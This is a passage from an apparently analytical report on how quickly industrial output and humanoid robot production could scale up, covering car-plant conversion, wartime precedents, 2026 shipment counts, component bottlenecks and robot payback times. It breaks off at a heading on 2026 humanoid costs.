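A refinery has no such reserve because it separates crude oil in columns that work only at steady high temperatures, and stopping and restarting them is slow, wasteful and sometimes dangerous. Iron that cools inside a blast furnace can ruin it. Glass furnaces, cement kilns and many chemical plants are also expensive to stop, so their owners run them day and night and shut them mainly for repairs. Oil & Gas Journal's *US refining* reports that American refineries averaged 90.4 per cent utilisation between 1924 and 1940, and that recent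 years have been similar, despite a century of improvements in equipment and management.

At the other extreme, Binder assumes a 40-hour working week for construction, so cranes and diggers are idle about as much as the lathe factory's machines. Construction also matters more than almost any other industry, because buildings and other structures make up about half of the capital in Binder's calculation. Night work on building sites requires floodlights and neighbours who will accept the noise, and it doesn't make concrete set faster. Even so, crews working in shifts could probably shorten many projects by months.

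Mining is harder to judge, and I think Binder's figure may mislead.

Binder sets the mining week at 46 hours, from official statistics on average weekly hours. Those statistics usually record how long an employee works, and a mine with three crews can run for most of the week while each miner works 46 hours. If the equipment ran for only 46 hours, running it for all 168 hours of the week would let mines produce 3.7 times as much. The Federal Reserve's capacity utilisation rate implies that they could produce only 14 per cent more. For mines that already work in shifts, the possible increase is probably much closer to 14 per cent, so an economy that depends on them may not be able to reach the 168-hour level.

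Supplies of materials limit the gain from longer hours, just as they limit the gain from extra workers. If every machine shop in the country went from 32 hours of cutting a week to 140, they would need more than four times as much steel. In the first months, total output would therefore rise by much less than the idle hours would suggest.

The gain would be larger later, because running equipment for longer hours also reduces how much new equipment an economy has to build. If machine tools run three times as many hours, a growing industry needs a third as many of them for the same output. In Binder's model of the transition, running equipment around the clock cuts the time to the first doubling of energy output from 4.3 years to 2.4.

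Running machines for longer also wears them out faster. Binder's main calculation ignores this and, like official statistics, assumes equipment loses value at the same yearly rate however long it runs. That is reasonable for buildings and pipelines, which deteriorate mostly from rust and weather, but it understates wear on spindles, bearings and truck engines. Binder finds that if all wear rose in proportion to output, the fastest growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points at the emergency level and 9 points at 168 hours a week. These reductions are small compared with annual growth rates of 85 and 138 per cent.

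### The billion-robot estimate

Converting factories attracts more attention than running night shifts because the car industry is much bigger than the robot industry. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman said that car makers produced more than 60 million cars a year and earned over $2 trillion, while robot makers produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots and earned tens of billions of dollars. He said that converted car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same mass of machinery as before.

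Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), set out a similar calculation in full:

$$\frac{90\ \text{million cars} \times 1{,}500\ \text{kg} \times 0.5}{80\ \text{kg per robot}} \approx 840\ \text{million robots a year}$$

The 0.5 allows for capacity lost in conversion, and Todd rounds the result to about a billion. Shulman's 60 million cars give slightly more than a billion if they weigh the same and no capacity is lost. The two estimates agree, but they are not independent evidence, since both assume that a factory's capacity can be measured in kilograms.

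Todd thought that car factories might reach this level in under five years, but acknowledged that some other input, such as a particular sensor, could run short. Todd also asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible the plan was. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, even if production doubled every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years.

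Car plants are a good place to start because cars and robots both contain electric motors, batteries, wiring, sensors and metal frames, and neither needs the dust-free rooms used to make chips. Car makers also know how to deliver thousands of parts to a moving assembly line on time. These similarities aren't enough to work out how many robots a plant could make in place of each car.

### Floor space instead of weight

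In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) compare factories by annual output per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. Denain and Rivière base their humanoid estimate on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the robot maker Agility aims to build 10,000 robots a year. They assume RoboFab will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot.

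At 0.1 cars per square foot, the world's 90 million cars a year need about 900 million square feet. The same floor would produce:

$$900\ \text{million sq ft} \times 0.09 \approx 80\ \text{million humanoids a year}$$

Todd's calculation implies that a plant could build about nine robots in place of each car, whereas the floor-space figures imply about 0.9.

Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a converted car plant could make, because the time it takes to make a part is not proportional to its weight. A press can stamp a car's steel roof in seconds. A robot's wrist weighs much less, but making it requires fitting a motor, a reducer, bearings and a position sensor into a small space, connecting them and testing that the joint moves accurately. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The big presses that shape much of a car's mass cannot cut the teeth of a precision gear, so part of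 the plant's capacity cannot be converted to making robots.

Revenue provides a rough check on the estimates based on weight and floor space. If an industry with $2 trillion of revenue made a billion robots and its revenue stayed the same, each robot would have to sell for $2,000. Todd thinks mass production might eventually bring the manufacturing cost down to about that, but early robots would cost far more. At the $30,000 Binder assumes, $2 trillion would buy 67 million robots, which is close to the floor-space estimate.

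The 80 million is still shaky because it depends on RoboFab, which has not met its target and now makes between 150 and 500 robots a year. At that rate per square foot, the world's car factories, once converted, would make only about 2 to 6 million humanoids. But a robot takes up less room than a car, and a mature line might fit more of them into the same building. Lines three times as dense would raise the total to about 240 million, still far below a billion. A shortage of reducers would hold output well below any of these figures at first.

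Eighty million robots a year would still be 16 times the world's stock of industrial robots, and 5,000 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate manufacturers built in 2025. The world could get a useful share of that output without giving up cars, since converting an eighth of the floor space would be enough for 10 million humanoids a year.

### What happened in wartime

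Shulman and Todd both point to the Second World War, when American car companies turned to making weapons. After the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, the companies cleared their lines and began to make trucks, engines, guns and aircraft parts. Many plants were producing for the war by the end of that year, but Shulman notes that converting American industry as a whole took several years.

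Much of the output came from new buildings. Ford began building the Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941. The plant completed its first aircraft in 1942 but did not reach its goal of about one an hour until 1944. Chrysler built a new tank plant near Detroit rather than convert a car line. These companies mainly switched their engineers, managers, workers and suppliers to war production. Refineries had few spare hours, so they also had to expand. Oil & Gas Journal reports that refiners began to add substantial capacity when the country entered the war, after a decade of growth at 1.3 per cent a year.

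Synthetic rubber had almost no existing industry to convert. According to Denain and Rivière, building one took four years, even with enormous government funding and the urgency of war.

Denain and Rivière also compare how fast production grew before and after several sudden rises in demand. A multiplier of 2 means each year's output was twice the previous year's. The last column shows the later multiplier as a doubling time for annual output.

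| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
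| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases considered most comparable to robots, the multiple by which production grew each year rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar shock today, production of four-legged robots would double every 5 to 8 months instead of the current 10. Production of industrial arms, wheeled robots and drones would double every 10 to 16 months.

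The fastest rows are the least useful for predicting a long boom, because rubber and tanks grew from very little and a small output is easier to multiply than a large one. Shells are a simple product with established factories, yet their output grew by only 70 per cent a year. The figure for drones looks low compared with Ukraine's record, where producers started in small workshops, with almost no conventional factories, and reached more than 2 million drones a year. A simple product made from parts that are already plentiful may not need converted plants, but a humanoid robot is not such a product.

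Wartime governments could order firms to stop making cars, but a company that hopes to sell robots has no such power. It might not need it, since robots that replaced workers cheaply could be so profitable that car makers would choose to switch to making them. Denain and Rivière say it is unclear whether the historical cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robot production.

### Kokotajlo's faster forecast

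Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Todd's essay with a more optimistic reading of the same history. Kokotajlo had the impression that combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then roughly doubled each year. On that basis, he guessed that a world without advanced AI, but as committed to robots as the Allies were to weapons, could go from 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion in five years.

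That requires tenfold growth every year for five years, which is faster than the precedent. If output grew tenfold in the first year and then doubled in each of the next four, it would reach 1.6 million. At the pace of American tank production, it would reach about 18 million after five years and take nearly eight to reach a billion. Todd made the same objection, that the wartime economy had not quite managed tenfold growth for so long, but also thought that profit margins of 90 per cent or more would create huge incentives.

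Kokotajlo's second guess assumed artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Such a system might study two decades of records from firms such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics and, within a week, produce a plan to refit existing factories. The refit would take six months and bring production to about a million robots a year. Production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Part of his reasoning is that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, so better management can evidently get a company past many delays that look physical.

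The forecast of a million humanoids a year is more plausible than the forecast of a billion. Making a million a year would need about 11 million square feet of floor space, which is less than that of four large car plants. Refitting four plants in six months would be fast, but within the range of what car companies already do. Making a billion a year would need about 11 billion square feet, about twelve times the floor space of all the world's car factories. Even if superintelligence designed production lines four times as dense, most of the floor space would have to be in other converted buildings or new ones, and the machines to equip it would also have to be obtained. Kokotajlo called the forecasts wild guesses, and also allowed for unfamiliar technology such as nanotechnology, to which these floor-space calculations would not apply.

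### Retooling a car plant today

Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their main example is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which has 3 million square feet of floor space and took 8 to 10 months to convert from petrol to electric vehicles. A new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more, so conversion could save more than a year.

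Converting an existing factory would save much less time in China, where companies usually build a new one in 10 to 12 months and sometimes in 6 to 9. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars in 8 months. A Chinese robot maker might therefore prefer a new building designed for robots to an old one full of presses and paint booths.

Ford's refit is also easier than the change from cars to humanoids. An electric car still needs a welded body, paint, seats, glass and wheels, and many of the same people can fit them. A humanoid line needs different assembly stations, and equipment to calibrate and test dozens of joints. The building, power supply, loading docks and trained workforce would still be useful, but Denain and Rivière think that setting up the line matters more than the building. That involves installing precision equipment and proving that it works, developing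 the process, and training the workers. Eight to ten months is therefore closer to a minimum for the first conversion than to an average. Later conversions could be faster because engineers could copy a working line.

At an annual output of 0.09 humanoids per square foot, a plant the size of the one in Louisville could make about 270,000 humanoids a year, about 17 times the world's production in 2025. The owner would lose the plant's car output during the refit and afterwards. At the average output per square foot for car plants, that is about 300,000 vehicles a year, a large loss for one company but about a third of one per cent of world vehicle production.

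### Why reallocation saves little across the whole economy

Using the model of the transition, Binder found that converting the rest of the economy's buildings and machines would bring forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most, even though converting one car plant could multiply the world's output of humanoids.

The model divides the American economy into 71 sectors and calculates the fastest route to rapid growth while people keep consuming as much as they do today. This test allows the capital of any sector to be taken apart and its components used elsewhere. A shopping centre would yield mostly construction components, with some machinery and electronics. Some value is lost because an old building rarely suits its new purpose and machines may be useful only for parts. Binder varied the share recovered, and even an unrealistically high share made little difference.

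One reason is that most capital is already used to make things people need. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, but dismantling a food factory or a hospital would lower living standards, which the model does not allow. The other reason is that much of the capital an economy could best spare is housing, which is of little use for building factories even when empty. Letting people put off buying cars, furniture and other durable goods also had a negligible effect, because these make up less than 2 per cent of consumption.

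The model strictly limits cuts to consumption, but a wartime government could ration cars, close shops and put machine tools into empty warehouses. It still could not convert houses into power stations.

This result is consistent with the case for converting car plants. Robot factories are a tiny part of the economy's capital, so converting a few plants can multiply robot production many times without noticeably changing the total. Energy output is slow to double because power stations, grids and fuel supplies are large and expensive, and car plants cannot be converted into them. Binder also finds that a fast-growing economy would need the motor vehicle industry's share of output to rise from today's 1.8 per cent to 6.2 per cent. Converting every car factory would therefore create a shortage of trucks and other vehicles just as mines and building sites needed more of them.

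The early robots could help most by staffing night shifts. If they worked as well as people and ran for nearly every hour of the week, the 270,000 robots from one converted plant could do the work of about a million full-time employees. That would be enough to keep many existing machines running at night, as long as mines, steelworks and power stations could supply the materials and electricity.

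## Manufacturing robots in quantity: factories and components

One converted car plant might make 270,000 humanoids a year, about five times as many as the world will probably ship in 2026. Manufacturers can already assemble more humanoids than they sell. If demand rose sharply, they would run short first of precision gearboxes and then of factories. Suppliers now make enough gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. With two or three years to expand gearbox production and factories, manufacturers could probably make several million a year.

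### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, along with about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Between 2022 and 2025, annual production of humanoids doubled every six months, while production of arms grew at a rate that would double it in eight years. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it started from very few machines and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

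The trend has nearly held in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, according to 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times the 2025 figure, and annual output would be doubling about every seven months.

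Most of these robots still do not replace workers. More than 60 per cent of Counterpoint's first-half total went to entertainment, research, education and training-data collection. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehousing for 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots.

### Why the counts disagree

Other counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 humanoids worldwide to more than 40,000 from China alone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of them. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports a fourth, nearly 25,000 worldwide, from the research firm IDC. Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body, announced the highest count in August, as *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports.

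| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Whose robots |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | Worldwide |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | Worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | Worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Zhang Feng's industry body | over 40,000 | China only |

Small robots probably explain most of the gap. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months, but only 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). The company counts a humanoid as full-size if it is over 160 centimetres tall, has a powerful on-board computer, and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled, according to 财讯网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026).

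Counterpoint credited UBTECH with only about 1,000 robots, so it must have left out nearly all of the other 15,000. Adding them back raises Counterpoint's total to about 37,000. If IDC left them out too, its total would rise to about 40,000. But Zhang's organisation did not disclose how it counted, so the match could be a coincidence.

Other differences of definition matter less. 何 (2026) reports in *宇树人形机器人下线1.8万台，但上半年被智元反超* that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, excluding robots on wheels. Counterpoint apparently includes wheeled models, since Galbot, the third-largest maker in its count, sells them. Some counts may also include a robot when it leaves the production line, and others when a customer accepts it. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Those figures differ by less than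 10 per cent, so timing cannot explain the gap between 22,000 and 40,000 robots.

The lower counts are the better guide to how much human work robots could take over, but even they overstate it. They include Unitree's popular G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall and could not reach much of the equipment in the lathe factory.

The counts agree more closely on who makes the robots. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Zhang gave the same share, despite a total twice as large. IDC's figure of 77.9 per cent seems to be the share sold in China rather than made there. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a higher share from IDC's data, presumably by counting makers. China's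 lead has grown since 2025, when its companies shipped about 90 per cent, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis cited in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Robots that help to make robots

On 12 September 2026, UBTECH started production at a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes how some of the company's own robots work there alongside human operators, unstacking goods, arranging them on pallets, loading them and carrying them around the building.

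All of these jobs involve moving materials. The factory also uses robotic arms and self-driving carts, but Gasgoo mentions no humanoids that fit joints, connect cables or test finished robots. People presumably still do most of that work, with help from the arms, and also repair the machines and handle other problems. The plant mainly assembles parts, so its robots do little to replace the people who make motors, gears and chips elsewhere.

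The line finishes a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year. If the line ran for 140 hours a week, like the lathe factory at its emergency level, it could make about 44,000 a year in the same floor space.

UBTECH has little reason to run it that hard yet. At the end of 2025 it could already make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year, according to 廖, but it sold only 921 in the next six months. Leju, another Chinese maker, shipped 650 humanoids in the same period. 杭 (2026) reports in *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* that Leju's new automated line finishes one every 30 minutes. At 140 hours a week, that would come to about 14,600 a year. Orders may be catching up with capacity. Leju signed an export order for more than 10,000 robots in August, and UBTECH has raised its 2026 shipment target for one series of factory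 robots to 5,000.

### What goes into a humanoid

Actuators, the units that move a humanoid's joints, account for about half the cost of its parts. The table gives the shares from McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, along with how ready suppliers are for mass production. Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest.

| Parts | Share of parts cost | Readiness for mass production |
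|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Plenty of motors; possible shortages of precision gears, roller screws and magnets |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Plenty of cameras; few makers of force and touch sensors |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | Plenty of chips, but no standard system with safety certification |
| Frame | 5–10% | Could become standard quickly once designs settle |
| Battery | 5–10% | Plenty of cells, thanks to electric cars |

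An actuator contains an electric motor, which spins fast but with little force. In a rotating joint such as an elbow, a precision gearbox called a reducer makes the rotation slower and stronger. In other joints, a screw turns the rotation into a straight push or pull. An encoder measures the joint's position so that the robot's computer can correct the movement.

According to McKinsey, suppliers of these parts won't invest in high-volume production lines while orders are small, but robots will stay too expensive to attract large orders until suppliers make that investment. Companies such as Tesla therefore design their own actuators. A surge in demand would give suppliers the large orders they need to justify investing, so they could probably expand much faster than they are now.

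### How many robots the parts would allow

Denain and Rivière calculate a ceiling for each component by dividing the world's yearly output by the number that one robot needs. For planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, the calculation is:

$$\frac{3\ \text{million reducers a year}}{6\ \text{per humanoid}} = 500{,}000\ \text{humanoids a year}$$

Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and suppliers make about 2 million a year. A humanoid needs four, so they set the same limit of about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers also make about 12 million strain-wave reducers a year, which are compact enough for wrists. That would be enough for a million humanoids at 12 per robot.

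The next table lists the scarcest components. Its last column shows the output needed to build 10 million humanoids a year, as a multiple of today's output.

| Component | Humanoids a year from today's output | Multiple needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 10x |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8x |
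| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7x |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4x |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3x |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2x |

Most other parts are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of them. Bearings, batteries, wiring and motion-sensing chips are similarly abundant.

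These ceilings assume that robot makers could buy the entire world supply, which they could not. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that a four-legged robot needs four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 built in 2025 used more than a tenth of the supply. Industrial arms also use reducers, and factories would keep buying arms. However, the ceilings for screws, sensors and motors may be too low, because companies publish little about how many they make.

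Robot makers could also design around a shortage. For example, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base has no thighs, so it needs fewer planetary reducers than a walking robot. Many factories have flat floors and could use such robots.

Humanoid production is still well below the limit set by reducer supply. The roughly 54,000 humanoids of 2026 need about a tenth of the world's planetary reducers. If shipments kept growing 3.4-fold a year and reducer output stayed flat, humanoids would need more than the entire supply in 2028.

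### What dexterous hands would change

The 500,000 figure assumes a fairly cheap robot with simple hands, which could not do much of a machinist's work. A hand that can pick up a small screw and turn it needs many more actuators. Denain and Rivière say Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 in each hand. McKinsey gives 28 actuators in the body and 50 in the hands, which suggests about 25 in each hand.

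Suppose that McKinsey's lower figure is right and that every actuator in the hands needs a small strain-wave reducer. The robot then needs 62 of these reducers instead of 12:

$$\frac{12\ \text{million reducers a year}}{12 + 50\ \text{per humanoid}} \approx 190{,}000\ \text{humanoids a year}$$

Strain-wave reducers would then be the scarcest part. If each hand had 50 actuators, the limit would fall to about 107,000, only twice the likely output for 2026.

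The true limit for such robots could be even lower, because reducers for fingers are much smaller than those for other joints, and existing production lines may not be able to make them. It could also be higher if designers use something other than reducers. One Chinese supplier showed a roller screw 1.5 millimetres across for robot fingers at the Beijing conference in August, according to 东方财富网's *出货已超4万台 工厂准备好为“人形”买单了吗？* (2026).

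Denain and Rivière doubt that hands would slow the first wave of production much, since logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing do not require full dexterity. Better software can also make up for simple hardware, and the company Physical Intelligence has already used basic grippers for precise tasks. But simple hands are enough for only some jobs, so manufacturers might build 10 million robots that move boxes years before they could build 10 million that can rewire a house.

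### How quickly suppliers could make more reducers

Reducers are hard to make well, but much easier than computer chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, in line with suppliers' current plans. That would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

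They are optimistic partly because Chinese suppliers accept lower profits than the established Japanese ones and work close to the robot makers. When a gearbox fails a test, the supplier can bring a new version within days.

McKinsey is more cautious, especially about strain-wave reducers. Only a few companies make them, and a new line needs special tools, precise measuring equipment and long testing before customers will trust its products. McKinsey thinks cycloidal reducers would be easier to produce in large numbers. Denain and Rivière's figures put them among the scarcest parts today, but a scarce part can still be fairly easy to make more of. If McKinsey is right, the number of simple robots could grow fairly quickly, while robots with strain-wave reducers in every finger would take longer.

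### Roller screws and force sensors

A planetary roller screw has threaded rollers between the screw and its nut that spread the load, so a small actuator can push very hard. Current output of these screws would be enough for about 1.5 million humanoids a year, three times as many as the supply of reducers allows. McKinsey still considers a shortage of roller screws the more acute risk, because few companies make them, delivery takes a long time and robot designers have few substitutes.

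China is weak in this area. Domestic suppliers met less than a fifth of its demand for high-precision roller screws in August 2026, according to an analyst quoted by 东方财富网, and many of their mass-produced screws failed to meet the standard. Chinese companies also import many of the tiny motors and precise sensors in robot hands. More than half of the 100 most important suppliers of robot parts are Chinese, as Stanciuc notes, but they don't make all the parts that robot makers need.

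Output figures may also overstate how many parts suppliers can make that are good enough for factory work. The founder of a Chinese parts company told reporters that robot makers mostly ask for more capacity and lower prices, and that few yet check strictly how precise the parts are or how long they last. Parts durable enough for a robot in a dance show may fail within two years in a factory.

Sensors that measure force and torque in several directions could also hold up production. Suppliers have to calibrate them carefully, with little automation, and carmakers don't buy them in the huge numbers that made cameras and batteries cheap. If the supply of reducers grew twentyfold but the supply of these sensors stayed the same, the world could still make only 1.25 million humanoids a year.

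### Magnets and export controls

Strong, light motors need permanent magnets that contain rare-earth metals, usually neodymium. China controls about 69 per cent of rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of magnet processing and refining, according to McKinsey. In April 2025, the Chinese government began requiring licences to export several rare earths and magnets that contain them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that magnet supply problems affected production of Optimus.

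World output figures do not show this risk. Electric cars use large numbers of the same kind of magnet, so plenty exist, but an American company may not be allowed to import them. Chinese robot makers, which already ship nearly all of the world's humanoids, can buy the magnets at home. Export controls on magnets would therefore change where companies build robots more than how many they build, at least until China stopped being the main producer.

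Other countries also have some leverage, because China imports most of its best roller screws. If both sides restricted exports, Chinese factories could run short of screws while American ones ran short of magnets, and total production would fall. Either side could develop its own supply, but it would have to build and test new production lines just when robot makers wanted to expand.

### New factories and the people to run them

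Denain and Rivière argue that output cannot grow much faster than its current trend until new factories open. Building a factory takes 6 to 12 months in China and at least two years in most Western countries. In the three years after a surge in demand, Chinese companies could therefore build three or four generations of factories, correcting the mistakes of each in the next, while a Western company starting from bare ground might finish only one.

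They probably underestimate how much existing factories could make in the first year. If the Liuzhou plant and Leju's line both ran for 140 hours a week, together they could make about 58,000 humanoids a year, which is probably more than the whole industry will ship in 2026. Suppliers already make enough reducers for that many robots. The wait for new buildings would matter more once production reached a few hundred thousand a year.

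Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space at Denain and Rivière's figure of 0.09 robots per square foot. They compare this to 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. The Liuzhou plant's planned output is lower, at 0.07 robots per square foot, which would raise the total to about 150 million square feet. That total assumes a single shift, and factories of the same kind running 140 hours a week would need only about 35 million square feet.

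Each of the 20 factories would take about 2,000 people to build, or 40,000 in all. Based on battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière estimate that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train people while the factories were being built.

The estimate for running the factories may be much too low. Agility planned to employ 500 people in RoboFab's 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Large factories usually need fewer people per product, so the real number should be between the estimate and 800,000. Even 800,000 is less than 1 per cent of China's manufacturing workforce. The suppliers might need even more people, since they would be making 20 times as many planetary reducers as they do now.

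### What production could reach by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so demand is almost unlimited. The table shows the yearly production rate they think the world could reach by the end of 2030.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
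| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million, perhaps 20 million | No figure |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The scenario lasts three years, but companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of rapid growth in humanoid production. Drone production could grow sooner, because drone makers depend less on special factories. Making more than 15 million humanoids a year would require reducer output to expand unusually fast, and the robots would probably need simple hands.

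A second method gives higher numbers. Denain and Rivière assume that the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, and that growth then accelerates as much as it did in past surges in demand, mostly in wartime. This gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The lower ranges are more believable because they account for the parts that robots need, such as the 22 precision reducers in each humanoid, which tank factories did not have to obtain.

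The starting point of 200,000 now looks cautious. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about 64,000. That rate would reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every ten months, and it has recently been doubling every seven months.

Market researchers expect far fewer robots, because they don't assume a sudden leap in ability. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 humanoids in 2030 and IDC more than 750,000. Such forecasts have tended to rise. IDC's latest forecast is about 50 per cent higher than its previous one, and Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

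Even if factories made 10 million humanoids a year, the robots would replace human labour slowly at first. If each worked as well as a person and ran almost without stopping, a year's production could do the work of about 40 million full-time employees, roughly 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, without superhuman AI to direct it, and they mostly ignore robots that build other robots. Either development could make growth faster, though they expect robots that build robots to speed up production only after the first few waves, when large numbers are at work. AI management could help sooner, for example by designing joints that need fewer reducers or by finding out why a new production line keeps making faulty screws. But suppliers would still have to wait for more gear-cutting and grinding machines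 to be built.

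## What a robot costs and how soon it pays for itself

Factories and their suppliers will expand as fast as these limits allow only if customers want the robots, and customers will usually want a robot that soon earns back its price. A robot that worked as well as a person, day and night, would earn back its price within months. The humanoids at work in 2026 are mostly slower than people and need people nearby, and an expensive one could wear out before paying for itself. If robots earned back their price in six weeks, the economy would still take longer than that to double, because each robot needs machines and buildings that cost far more than it does.

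### Three estimates

The payback time of a robot is:

$$\text{payback time} = \frac{\text{price} + \text{installation}}{\text{yearly value of the work replaced} - \text{yearly running costs}}$$

The value of a robot's work is the hourly cost of a worker, multiplied by the hours the robot runs and by its speed compared with a person's. A robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed replaces 2,000 hours of human work, or about one full-time employee.

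Forethought supposes that humanoids with human abilities were available tomorrow at $100,000 each. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and twice that because AI would direct it as skilfully as the best workers. Its work would therefore be worth $240,000 a year, and it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes a price of $30,000 and values the work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. That comes to about $263,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks.

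The two yearly values are almost the same, although Binder assumes higher pay and longer hours and Forethought assumes greater skill. Nearly all the disagreement is about the robot's price. At $100,000, Binder's robot would take 4.6 months to pay for itself. Forethought's would take ten months if it were only as productive per hour as an average worker.

Neither calculation subtracts running costs. Todd estimates them, but gives a cost per hour instead of a payback time. A $10,000 robot that works non-stop for three years costs about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance at 33 per cent of the price each year roughly doubles that, and electricity adds $0.03. Computing might cost $10 an hour at first, based on the price of OpenAI's most expensive model when Todd wrote. That cost would become negligible within six years if algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year.

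The table puts the three on the same footing by valuing an hour of work at $30 in Todd's case too.

| | Forethought | Binder | Todd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Yearly value of its work | $240,000 | $263,000 | $263,000 |
| Running costs per hour | None | None | $10.40, later $0.40 |
| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks, later 2 weeks |

Todd's $10,000 is what a robot might cost after production has grown a thousandfold. Todd gives the current price as $100,000. By the same calculation, a robot at that price with $10 computing pays for itself in eight and a half months.

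Computing could already be much cheaper than $10 an hour. Binder puts the cost of a server with eight AI chips, including its share of the data centre, at $425,000. On a central estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, that server could control 30 robots at once. Spread over four years, the hardware cost would be about 40 cents per robot per hour. But plausible estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000, so the 40-cent figure is little more than a reason not to treat $10 as a minimum.

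### What humanoids cost in 2026

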